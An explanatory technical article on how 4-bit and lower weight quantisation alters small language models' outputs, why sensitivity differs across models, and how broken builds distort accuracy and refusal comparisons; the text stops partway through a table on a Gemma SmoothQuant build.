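# How weight quantisation changes language model outputs and distorts comparisons between small models

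## What quantisation does to a model, and how it can distort a comparison

Quantisation makes a trained language model smaller by storing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in fewer bits. Even a small model may have several billion weights. Developers usually publish them at 16 bits each, and a 4-bit copy replaces each one with one of about sixteen permitted values. llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program that runs models on ordinary computers, has a conversion tool called *quantize*. The tool's manual lists Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1-8B at 14.96 GiB in 16 bits and 4.58 GiB in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Text generation on the same machine rises from 29 to 72 tokens a second.

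The rounding happens after training, and nothing in the model adapts to it, so the copy is a slightly different model. How different depends on the model, the format and the tool. A difference between the 4-bit copies of two models therefore may not be a difference between the models themselves. Below, *original* means the 16-bit model, and *build* means any one quantised copy of it, made with a particular format, tool and settings. One original can have dozens of builds.

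A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it multiplies its inputs by its weights, layer after layer, to produce a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives a probability for each possible next token. *Greedy decoding* adds the most probable token to the text at every step. The *margin* at a step is the difference in log-probability between the two most probable tokens. It equals the difference between their logits, because the shared divisor cancels.

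### Rounding eight weights

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes it for 8 bits, where a group of weights is scaled so that the largest absolute value becomes 127, and each weight is then rounded to a whole number. For 4 bits, the largest absolute value becomes 7 instead. If the largest absolute value in a group of eight weights is 0.70, the step between neighbouring levels, called the *scale*, is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives a whole number between −7 and 7, which fits into four bits. The file stores these whole numbers and the scale, and the software that runs the model multiplies each number by the scale to restore the weights.

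| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Whole number in the file | Restored weight | Rounding error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| −0.18 | −1.8 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| −0.44 | −4.4 | −4 | −0.40 | +0.04 |
| 0.27 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.03 |

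The *rounding error* is the build's weight minus the original's, and it never exceeds half a step, here 0.05. The largest weight is unchanged, and the two smallest become zero. At 8 bits the step would be 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055, and the largest possible error would be about eighteen times smaller. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the usual approximation, in which errors are spread evenly across the step and each extra bit cuts their variance about fourfold.

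The largest weight sets the step for all the others, so one unusually large weight makes the grid coarser for its neighbours. This is one reason quantisation damages some models more than others. Tools limit the damage by splitting each weight matrix into short groups, each with its own scale. Many formats also store an offset, the group's minimum, and space sixteen levels evenly from the minimum to the maximum. For the same eight weights, the levels then run from −0.44 to 0.70 in steps of 0.076, and the largest error falls from 0.04 to 0.032. The error falls because no levels are placed below −0.44, where this group has no weights.

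The effect of these errors on the output depends on the inputs. A layer multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products, so errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If all eight inputs equal 1, the original group adds up to 0.22 and the rounded group to 0.20. If the third input is 10 and the rest stay at 1, the original group gives 0.58 but the rounded group still gives 0.20, because the third weight was rounded to zero.

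### Bits per weight

Scales and offsets take up space as well, so a "4-bit" build uses more than four bits per weight. *Bits per weight* is the average with this overhead included. *MXCode* (2026) gives the formula for a block with one scale: the bits of each element, plus the bits of the scale divided by the number of elements that share it. An offset adds to the overhead in the same way. For 4-bit weights in groups of 64, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset, the result is

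4 + (16 + 16) / 64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

Halving the group to 32 gives 4 + 32/32 = 5.0, so the finer grid uses half a bit more per weight. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, reports the same figures for builds from mlx-lm, a package for running models on Apple computers, which uses groups of 64 by default. The 8-bit build with groups of 64 comes to 8.5.

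Quantisation labels are only a rough guide to bits per weight. llama.cpp's Q4_K type packs 256 weights into a block. According to *block_Q4_K*, a reference page from the software company Modular, each block contains 128 bytes of 4-bit values, 12 bytes of scales and minimums for the groups inside the block, and two 16-bit numbers for the whole block. That makes 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. But a Q4_K_M *file* is a mixture in which some weight matrices get more bits than Q4_K provides. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at a nominal 4.5, llama.cpp measures 4.89 on Llama-3.1-8B, and Kaya gives 5.00 for builds of models with three to four billion weights. Anyone who wants to compare builds of equal size has to calculate bits per weight from the files.

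### How the formats differ

Round-to-nearest uses only the weights. *Calibrated quantisers* also run sample text through the model and use the inputs that reach each layer to decide how to round. ("Calibrated" here doesn't refer to whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.) The best known are GPTQ and AWQ, which address the problem of the large third input in different ways.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded so that the layer's output on a sample of text changes as little as possible. If two inputs usually rise together, it can add the amount that rounding removes from one input's weight to the other input's weight. The paper's sample was 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from a general web corpus. A different sample would generally produce a different quantised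 model.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, enlarge the weights that meet large inputs before rounding and shrink those inputs by the same factor. Without rounding the two operations would cancel exactly; with it, the error on the enlarged weights counts for less. In the example above, doubling the third weight turns 0.04 into 0.08, which rounds to 0.10, and with the input halved from 10 to 5 the group adds up to 0.70. The original gave 0.58 and plain rounding 0.20. On OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, doubling the most exposed 1% of channels before 3-bit rounding brought perplexity from 23.54 down to 11.92, against 10.86 for the original. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

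Neither method needs its own file format, and builds with the same number of bits per weight can differ in how much quantisation damages them. mlx-lm writes AWQ builds in the same 4.5-bit layout as its plain ones, yet Kaya found that for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, the AWQ build lost only a little over half as much likelihood as the plain build on the original model's own replies.

NF4 needs no sample text. Dettmers and colleagues observed that trained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, so they placed the sixteen levels at quantiles of that curve, which should give each level about the same number of weights. The levels are therefore closer together near zero and further apart towards the edges. Each block of 64 weights shares one scale. A 32-bit scale would add half a bit per weight, and rounding the scales themselves reduces this to 0.127 bits.

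llama.cpp's k-quants apply scales at two levels. In Q4_K, each group of 32 weights has its own 6-bit scale and minimum, and a super-block of 256 weights holds the two numbers that restore those to their true size. Without an importance matrix, the tool chooses the scales from the weights alone. With one, it gives more weight to rounding errors that meet large inputs, using squared activations that llama.cpp collects from a calibration text. (Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer.)

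The matrix is optional, though the manual calls it "highly recommended", and the format has the same name with or without it. Its effect can be drastic at the lowest bit widths. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, kept the source weights, software and mix of types fixed and tested Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at three levels below 4 bits. The model solved none of 164 programming tasks without a matrix and between 76 and 113 with one.

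*Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) defines MXFP4 as one of a family of formats in which a block of numbers shares one scale. An MXFP4 block has 32 elements, each a 4-bit floating-point number with a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The 8-bit scale has to be a power of two. According to *Cruella* (2026), this lets hardware apply the scale with a shift instead of a multiplication, and the total is only 4.25 bits per weight. But the scale cannot fit the group exactly. For the eight weights above it would be 1/8, which turns 0.70 into 0.75 and −0.31 into −0.25, both larger errors than any in the table.

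LLM.int8() rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. It keeps about 0.1% of the dimensions at 16 bits, those in which some activation exceeds 6 in size, because rounding them badly damaged larger models (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). Activations depend on the text, so the error also varies with the text instead of being a fixed change to the weights. The other formats here round only weights, but Kurt notes that some llama.cpp operations briefly round activations to 8 bits while they compute. The output of those builds can therefore depend on the software as well as the file.

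### From a moved logit to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, small errors in the weights often cause large changes in the output. For example, a user asks a yes-or-no question, and the original model's only serious candidates for the first token are "Yes" with a logit of 2.10, "No" with 2.04 and "It" with 0.50. Their probabilities are 47%, 44% and 9%. If rounding lowers the logit of "Yes" by 0.10, which is more than its 0.06 lead over "No", and leaves the other two unchanged, "Yes" drops to 44% and "No" rises to 46%, so greedy decoding picks "No" instead.

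If the software drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, this would be a change of two or three points, which would take thousands of runs to notice. With greedy decoding, the original answers "Yes" every time and the build answers "No" every time. The build then computes its second token from a reply that begins with "No", and will probably go on to justify that answer. From that point the two replies can differ completely, even if the build would have continued exactly like the original from the same opening.

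The runner-up replaces the leading token when rounding shifts the difference between their logits in its favour by more than the original margin. With a margin of 3, the same shift would not have changed the choice. Close decisions are therefore the ones that change, and a build can look almost perfect on average and still produce different text. Kaya shows this with 8-bit builds. Regenerating 100 replies from the same 16-bit weights gave identical text every time for both models checked, so the software was not adding noise. The 8-bit builds left the likelihood of reference text almost unchanged, yet most of their replies differed from those generated with the 16-bit weights.

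A *flip* is a changed outcome on a single item. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the overall rate unchanged. When they do not balance, the rate changes, which affects comparisons between models because they usually use that rate.

### What the gap between two builds contains

Let A and B be two models, and let the score be anything measured on both: accuracy, or the share of requests they refuse. Write the change in a model's score as the build's score minus the original's. Then

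**gap between the builds = gap between the originals + (change in A − change in B).**

For any score, quantisation changes the gap between two models, and so confounds the comparison, unless it moves both scores by the same amount in the same direction. Taking ten points from each model does a good deal of harm but leaves the gap unchanged, whereas taking five points from only one can reverse their order.

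In an extreme case, quantisation can reverse the ranking of two models, as happened with the plain-rounding baseline that Frantar and colleagues ran against GPTQ. On a standard text, the original OPT-1.3B has a perplexity of 14.63 and the original OPT-350M has 22.00, so the larger model is better by 7.37. Plain 4-bit rounding, with one grid for each whole row of a matrix, raises the larger model's perplexity by 33.54 to 48.17, and the smaller model's by 3.94 to 25.94. The smaller model is now ahead by 22.23, and someone who had only these builds would wrongly conclude that the original OPT-350M predicts text better. With GPTQ, also at 4 bits, the perplexities are 15.47 and 24.24, and the larger model leads by 8.77, close to the original gap.

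Short groups make such an extreme case less likely, but models' behaviour can still shift unequally under a current default. Kaya gave three small chat models 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and measured how often each complied. From the original to the 4-bit build, compliance changed by −10.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, −2.3 for Qwen2.5-3B and +3.8 for Qwen3-4B. If these changes are taken at face value, comparing the 4-bit builds would make Llama look 14.1 points more cautious relative to Qwen3 than comparing the originals would. Only Llama's change was statistically significant, so part of the 14.1 may be chance, but if Qwen3's true change were zero, the distortion would still be about ten points.

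The bracket also includes effects other than rounding. If the original ran in one program and the build in another, or if the scoring method treats the build's replies differently, the effect is counted in that model's "change" and looks just like damage to the weights. Comparing a build of A with the original of B does not avoid the problem, because all of A's change then enters the gap with no change in B to offset it. Even if rounding disturbs two models equally, their compliance rates may change by different amounts, because a model that complies with 3% of requests cannot fall by ten percentage points as one that complies with 45% can.

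### Why small models are the usual case

Small models fit on the machines people own, where they usually run as 4-bit copies. As Kaya points out, developers usually evaluate the original model, while people who chat with it on a laptop or phone run a 4-bit build, which a third party has often made with one command. llama.cpp also links to a web page that converts models without any installation. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises social scientists to start with small open models, mainly because others can then replicate the work.

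Size may make matters worse as well. Frantar and colleagues found that larger models generally lost less to rounding, with OPT-66B as an exception.

People who run a model locally now usually download a quantised file from a public registry. Patodiya found that registry operators or volunteers produce these files, and found no record of a functional test in the registry pages or file metadata examined. Someone comparing two models may therefore download a file built with an importance matrix for one and a file built without it for the other, both under the same format name.

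## Why the same number of bits harms some models more than others

Two builds with the same number of bits per weight can lose very different amounts of quality. The damage depends on how large the rounding errors are, and on how much the model's predictions change when a weight moves. A model's *loss* on a text is the average negative log-probability that it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For a trained model with small, independent rounding errors, a standard approximation is

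**increase in loss ≈ ½ (h₁e₁² + h₂e₂² + h₃e₃² + …)**

where *e* is the rounding error on one weight and *h* is the *curvature* for that weight, a measure of how steeply the loss climbs as the weight moves away from its trained value. A model can be fragile because its weights are hard to round, which makes the errors large, or because its loss climbs steeply, which makes even small errors expensive. Errors at 4 bits are often too big for the approximation to be accurate, but it helps to sort the proposed causes.

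### Outlying weights

In the earlier example of eight weights, the largest weight was 0.70, which gave steps of 0.10. Steps of that size round any weight smaller than 0.05 to zero. In a group whose largest weight is 0.07, the steps are only 0.01. Adding a single outlier of 0.70 to that group would make the largest possible error on the other weights ten times as large. Because the formula squares the errors, their effect on the loss could grow a hundredfold.

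Such outliers are common. Li, Hanna and colleagues (2025) found in *ICQuant* that in Llama2-7B, an older model from Meta, the 5% of weights with the largest magnitudes take up about half of the range between the smallest and the largest weight. Halving the range makes the steps as fine as adding one bit would, so in effect one bit of every weight is used to accommodate that 5%.

Giving short groups of weights their own scales only partly solves the problem, because the outliers are scattered. Li and colleagues tested whether outliers are spread evenly along each row of a weight matrix, and in most kinds of matrix about 97% of rows passed. The exception was the output matrix of the attention layers, where 62% of rows failed in Llama2-7B and 95% in Llama3-8B. If 5% of weights are outliers at random positions, a group of 64 contains three on average, and only about 4% of groups contain none.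 ICQuant therefore gives the outliers a separate grid and records their positions, which adds about 0.3 bits per weight. This cut the squared rounding error to roughly a quarter, as expected from halving the range, and a 3-bit build made this way performed better than plain 4-bit rounding.

This is good evidence that outliers cause much of the rounding error inside a model. It is weaker evidence about why quantisation harms some models more than others, because Li and colleagues found similar scatter in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

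### A few influential weights and activations

A few weights matter far more than the rest. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. Sun and colleagues identified *massive activations*, a small set of activation channels with values that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yu and colleagues identified *super weights*, which can severely damage a model when they are disturbed, and showed that preserving them can improve low-bit quantisation. Super weights have a very large *h* in the formula. If a model has a few of them, the harm from 4-bit quantisation may depend on how closely the grid fits their values.

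Bhandari and Wade also measured a large loss in Mistral-7B, which solved 54.5% of a set of school mathematics problems at 16 bits and 36.5% as an NF4 build. They did not trace the drop to particular weights, so super weights are only one possible explanation.

In two rows of Llama2-7B, Li and colleagues found that weights in the tails of the distribution were much less sensitive than weights near the centre. They estimated sensitivity from Fisher information, which is based on the squared gradient of the loss and serves as a stand-in for curvature. This result is compatible with the importance of super weights, because a weight's effect depends on the input it multiplies as well as on its size. Super weights are also so rare that two rows, out of more than a million in the model, would probably contain none. Still, the result counts against always protecting the largest weights. They may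 do harm mainly by increasing the quantisation scale they share with neighbouring weights, which are then rounded more coarsely.

### Length of training or learning rate

An influential account from 2024 blamed long training. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) used Pythia, a suite of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The study quantised checkpoints of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, with GPTQ at 2, 3 and 4 bits, and fitted a scaling law to the results:

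**increase in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)**

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* is the number of weights outside the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors), and *P* is the number of bits. Ten times as many training tokens multiply the damage by 3.4, while ten times as many weights cut it by about 40%. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by almost five. Under this law, 4-bit rounding would raise the loss of a 1-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens by 0.2, lowering the probability of each correct token by nearly a fifth on average. A 70-billion-weight model would have to train on 17 trillion tokens before rounding did the same damage. Small models trained for a long time, which are the ones people run on laptops, would fare worst.

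The paper's explanation was that weights change a lot early in training, so the model has to work despite large movements. Late in training they barely change, so rounding pushes them well outside their recent range.

But the *learning rate*, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also usually falls towards the end of training. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that this decay causes most of the damage that earlier researchers attributed to the number of tokens. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from six open training efforts, covering models with up to 32 billion weights trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The clearest case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for about ten trillion tokens before lowering it. The quantisation error rose quickly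 at first, then stayed fairly level while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate fell, the error rose sharply to well above any earlier value.

One training run can't completely separate the effect of learning rate decay from that of the number of tokens, because the decay comes at the end, when the token count is also highest. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate at different points, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The resulting models had comparable quantisation error, although the 2024 law predicts that the damage should triple over that span. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which damage had grown with the number of tokens. They saw the same growth under the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. When they held the rate constant and then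 lowered it over a short period, damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and did not grow in one with 160 million.

The accounts conflict over what happens when a developer trains on much more text but ends with the same learning-rate decay. The 2024 law predicts more damage, whereas the controlled runs at 160 million weights suggest little change. The law may have attributed an effect of the learning rate to the token count, since later Pythia checkpoints had also trained at lower learning rates. The paper's own explanation fits this reading, because a low learning rate makes late updates small. Token count may still have some effect, because the error rose slowly even while the learning rate was constant, and the controlled runs were tiny by current standards.

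The proposed mechanism is the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the sum of the curvatures over all the weights and found that it stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly as it decayed, much like the quantisation error. In models trained at smaller learning rates, rounding moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more, because the loss climbed more steeply around them. Of two models with similar 16-bit loss, rounding harmed the one trained at a peak learning rate of 0.003 less than the one trained at 0.001.

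Later training stages also affect how much quantisation harms a model. In 3-bit builds of SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage, general reasoning training greatly increased it, and instruction and preference training then reduced it again. Two chat models with the same architecture and the same amount of initial training could therefore differ in sensitivity because of their later training.

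#### Weight averaging as a remedy

Developers can reduce the damage from quantisation by averaging the weights of several checkpoints. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of two checkpoints, and it degraded less at 3 bits than either of them. In the 160-million-weight experiment, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged recent checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate. The averaged model was worse at 16 bits than the models trained with a decaying learning rate, but better than all of them at 3 bits.

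Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, explain when this should work. Averaging cancels some of the random fluctuation in the weights, but it also pulls the model back towards older, less trained checkpoints. If *w_d* is the share given to the checkpoint that is *d* places old, the two effects are

**lag = Σ d·w_d  and  remaining noise = Σ w_d².**

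An equal average of ten checkpoints has a lag of 4.5 checkpoints and keeps 10% of the noise variance. An average that gives linearly more weight to recent checkpoints has a lag of 3 and keeps about 13%. Noise does more harm when rounding is coarse, so in theory the equal average should do better at very low precision and the weighted average at higher precision. On OPT-125M, the ranking of the two did reverse between 4 bits and 2 bits. The more robust of two models at one bit width may therefore be the less robust at another.

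### Which layers are sensitive

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two parts each. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens and uses four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output. The other part, the *MLP*, processes each token separately and in most current models uses three larger matrices, named gate, up and down.

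Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026), in *Diagnosing FP4 Inference*, looked for the sensitive matrices in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They used MXFP4 and NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia with blocks half as long. Their tables start from a model with all seven kinds of matrix at 4 bits and show how far perplexity falls when one kind returns to 16 bits in every block. These are the results for MXFP4:

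| Matrix returned to 16 bits | 0.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (perplexity) | 36.71 | 7.31 | 6.02 |
| Up | −8.25 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
| Down | −7.92 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| Gate | −5.47 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Value | −5.26 | −0.15 | −0.07 |
| Output | −4.94 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Key | −3.25 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Query | −1.98 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Returning the MLP matrices to 16 bits has the largest effect at every model size, and also with NVFP4. This may be partly because they contain most of the weights, so restoring them removes more rounding. The paper's tables show far smaller effects at 7 billion weights than at 0.5 billion, although its text describes larger models as more sensitive.

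Outlying activations only partly explain this ranking. In the 7-billion-weight model, the largest input value to the down matrices is on average 80 times the 99.9th percentile, compared with 5.5 times for the up matrices. Yet the up matrices are almost as sensitive, and slightly more so in the smallest model.

Sensitivity doesn't follow a simple pattern with depth either. In the 7-billion-weight model, the MLP matrices are most sensitive in the last block. In the smallest model under MXFP4, some of the earliest blocks matter as much or more, and returning a single attention output matrix near the start to 16 bits lowers perplexity by 2.14. In the 14-billion-weight model, returning some early blocks to 16 bits makes perplexity slightly worse, presumably because errors in different places had been cancelling out.

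In the smallest model, the choice of format affected perplexity more than any single kind of matrix did. With everything at 4 bits, its perplexity was 36.71 in MXFP4 and 21.63 in NVFP4. In the 14-billion-weight model, the two formats gave 6.02 and 5.26. So a comparison between a very small model and a medium-sized one could give quite different results in the two formats, even though both count as 4-bit.

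### Qwen3 against Llama 3

Whole model families also seem to differ. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with their earlier results for Llama 3. With AWQ at 3 bits and groups of 128 weights, perplexity on web text rose from 9.2 to 11.6 for Llama 3 8B and from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base. They suggest that more thorough training leaves a model with less redundancy, and so less room for error.

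Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3. Rounding raised Llama 3's loss by 0.23 and Qwen3's by 0.83, which is 3.6 times as much. The 2024 scaling law would predict a factor of only 1.6 from the extra tokens, so other causes would have to explain much of the difference.

However, the Qwen3 figure may depend heavily on the particular build. Zheng and colleagues also ran AWQ with one scale per channel. At 3 bits, this did better than the grouped setting at every model size, although coarser scaling should do worse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it gave a perplexity of 14.4 instead of 23.8. With GPTQ at 4 bits, short groups helped, as expected, so something may have gone wrong in the grouped AWQ runs. If 14.4 is closer to what a sound build would give, Qwen3 lost only 1.4 times as much as Llama 3, and the extra training could explain the whole difference.

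The gap also appears mostly at very low precision. With 4-bit GPTQ and groups of 128, Qwen3-8B-Base went from 10.4 to 10.6. At 4 bits, the quantisation method matters at least as much as the model family. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the chat version of Qwen3-8B scored 74.7% at 16 bits, 73.4% with 4-bit GPTQ and 69.3% with 4-bit AWQ, both with groups of 128. It is a reasonable hypothesis that Qwen3 is more sensitive than Llama 3 at 3 bits, but I would not rely on it to correct a comparison between 4-bit builds.

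### Does grouped-query attention explain it?

In *Adapting Methods for Domain-Specific Japanese Small LMs*, Yasuno (2026) proposes a single architectural feature, grouped-query attention, to explain why some model families are fragile. Attention runs in several parallel *heads*, each of which compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and then mixes their values. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention several query heads share one set, which saves memory.

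Yasuno fine-tuned small models on questions about Japanese technical standards for rivers and sediment control, and compared three of them at 16 bits and as Q4_K_M builds. Qwen2.5-14B graded their answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. With quantisation, Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell from 2.42 to 2.14, and its number of perfect answers fell from 49 to 30. The average scores of Swallow-8B and ELYZA-JP-8B, which Yasuno describes as derivatives of Llama 3, rose by 0.01 and 0.03. Yasuno concludes that grouped-query attention is vulnerable to quantisation because an error in a shared key or value affects several heads at once, and that Llama 3 avoids this because it uses standard multi-head attention.

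Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, not standard multi-head attention. Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists it with eight key-value heads for every size, including the 8-billion-weight model. The fragile model and the robust ones therefore all use grouped-query attention, so it does not explain the difference between them, as had been proposed.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true, because the models share keys and values to different degrees. In Llama 3 8B, four query heads share each key-value head, and in Qwen2.5-7B seven do. Cim and colleagues found that returning the key or value matrices in Qwen2.5-7B to 16 bits helped much less than returning the down matrices. But sharing also makes the key and value matrices small, with about one thirty-seventh as many weights as a down matrix, so *per weight* they were roughly seven to eleven times as sensitive.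 Errors in shared keys and values may well be unusually harmful without being the main source of the damage.

A test of three models can show that a particular build lost quality. Qwen's drop of 19 perfect answers out of 100 is probably too large to be chance, although a fault in the conversion or the grading could also explain it, since the test used a single build and a single judge. The Llama gains are less convincing, because a rise of 0.01 is one extra point over 100 questions, and Yasuno treats a difference of 0.04 as noise elsewhere in the same paper.

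Three models are too few to establish why one of them lost quality. If two of the three descend from the same original, there are only two independent cases, and any difference between them could explain the result equally well. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 also differ in their training text, learning rates, vocabularies and layer sizes. Adding more models from the same two families would not help much. A better test would be to keep only the key and value matrices of the Qwen build at 16 bits and check whether the lost points came back. An even better one would be to train two models that are identical except that only one uses sharing.

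### Models that reuse their layers

Most language models apply each layer once per token. *Looped* models apply the same block of weights many times, so every loop repeats the same rounding errors. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026) tested the usual expectation that these errors build up. Across 33 models, including puzzle solvers, image models and language models, they found that the errors built up only when the loop never settled.

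In a settling loop, each pass changes the internal state less than the one before. Rounding then moves the point where the state comes to rest. If each step is at most *L* times as long as the previous one, with *L* below 1, and rounding adds an error *δ* on each pass, the total shift is at most

**δ + Lδ + L²δ + … = δ / (1 − L).**

For *L* = 0.93, a value measured in one puzzle solver, the error can reach at most about 14 times that of a single pass, however long the loop runs. An error that large can still ruin the answer. In an image generator whose loop does not settle, by contrast, the distance from the full-precision images rose from 40 at 10 steps to 304 at 100.

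Huginn, a looped language model, solved 42% of a set of school mathematics problems at full precision and 3% with 3-bit weights. When its last sixteen loops ran at full precision, it solved 40%. Quantisation had made the model's internal state settle on the wrong values, and the full-precision loops corrected it. Ouro, another looped language model, loses accuracy with extra loops even before quantisation, so the same repair may not work for it.

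Other researchers still attribute the collapse of looped models to accumulating bias. Kolawole and colleagues counter that unbiased random errors, drawn afresh on every pass, cause the same collapse once they are large enough. I find that fairly convincing for the puzzle solvers they tested, but the evidence for language models comes from only four models, at least one of them from the Ouro family.

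### How far sensitivity can be predicted

Size is the most useful thing to know in advance, but it is only a rough guide. With 4-bit GPTQ and groups of 128, Zheng and colleagues found these losses on MMLU for the Qwen3 chat models:

| Model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Points lost | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Even within this one family the smallest model is not the one that loses most. (It also had less to lose, since it started at 47.1% on a test where guessing gives 25%.)

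A formula fitted to one model family can be badly wrong for another. With the Pythia coefficients, the 2024 law predicts that 3-bit rounding should raise the loss of Llama 3 8B by about 2.0, but the measured increase with AWQ was 0.23. The quantiser settings and test texts differ, but hardly enough to explain a factor of almost nine. The law also has separate coefficients fitted to Llama and Qwen models, but fitting them requires quantising some models from a family before predicting the effect on the rest.

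Measuring the model itself works better. Kolawole and colleagues added a little random noise to a looped model's weights, ran one loop on 256 unlabelled inputs, and measured how far the state moved. They used this to predict how much weight error each of 18 models could tolerate before its accuracy halved. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to rank candidates but not to estimate how many points a build will lose. The 18 models were puzzle solvers, image models and others that run to a fixed point. None of these studies has a comparable test for an ordinary chat model's refusals or opinions, so checking those still requires making the build and comparing it with the original.

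## Checking that a build works before measuring its behaviour

A build that writes nonsense still gets a refusal rate, a bias score and an accuracy, and these numbers can look ordinary. Before measuring behaviour, an evaluator has to check that each build can answer questions at all. Most 4-bit builds pass this check. Failures come mainly from 2-bit and 3-bit builds, and from files of any precision that lack information the software needs.

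### What failure looks like

Broken builds rarely crash. Patodiya prompted four of them for a Python function that returns the length of a string. A 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B output "program9 demon1 bil mess(bil is sports Audi program program" and continued until it reached the token limit. A 3-bit build of the same model produced a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of its result, but left out the code to compute that result.

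A build can also produce text that reads well but makes no sense. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested 27 models on 429 rare English words, asking each model to use every word in a sentence and to define it. When asked to use "dirge", Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small IBM model, included the word in every sentence at about 2.6 bits per weight, but one of the sentences was "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". When asked to define the word, it suggested "dirge" was a misspelling of "dire", although the original model had defined it correctly. At this precision, correct definitions fell by 20% to 67% in all the models with fewer than two billion weights. The Q4_K_M builds of models with at least one billion weights showed no such loss.

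Each kind of failure tends to end up under a particular wrong label:

| Failure | In the transcript | Likely miscount |
|---|---|---|
| Word salad | Unrelated words, stray symbols, fragments of code | Compliance, because it contains no refusal phrase |
| Fluent text without content | An introduction or a restated request, then no answer | Compliance under a phrase list, harmless under a judge |
| Repetition loop | One line or paragraph repeated to the token limit | Whatever label fits the text before the loop |
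| Reply that never ends | Sensible text that stops mid-sentence at the limit | A wrong answer, because no final answer appears |
| Invented chat turns | The model writes the user's next message and replies to it | The label of a reply to a request nobody made |
| Unparseable answer | An answer in a form the scoring program can't read | A wrong answer |
| Empty reply | Nothing | Harmless |

A phrase search for refusals, such as "I can't help", will classify gibberish as compliance. *REFLECTOR* (2026) gives the example of the reply "####", which this method records as a successful attack. A language model acting as judge may instead classify gibberish as safe. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), the judge's instructions count a reply as safe if it gives only "benign or non-actionable information", and gibberish fits that description.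 The study also ran a separate gibberish detector.

Errors that make a model look safer are harder to notice. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists faults in safety evaluations, six of which made models look safer and only one less safe. Researchers usually look for a bug when harmful answers suddenly increase, but they have no reason to when no attack succeeds.

### A Gemma build with almost no valid replies

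In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested seven- and eight-billion-weight chat models from three families. One build, Google's Gemma-7B quantised with SmoothQuant, failed almost completely. SmoothQuant rounds both the weights and the activations to 8 bits. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests, the judge could label a reply safe, unsafe or invalid (unnatural or irrelevant). The other tests had no category for invalid replies.

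| Test and score | Original | SmoothQuant build |
|---|---:|---:|
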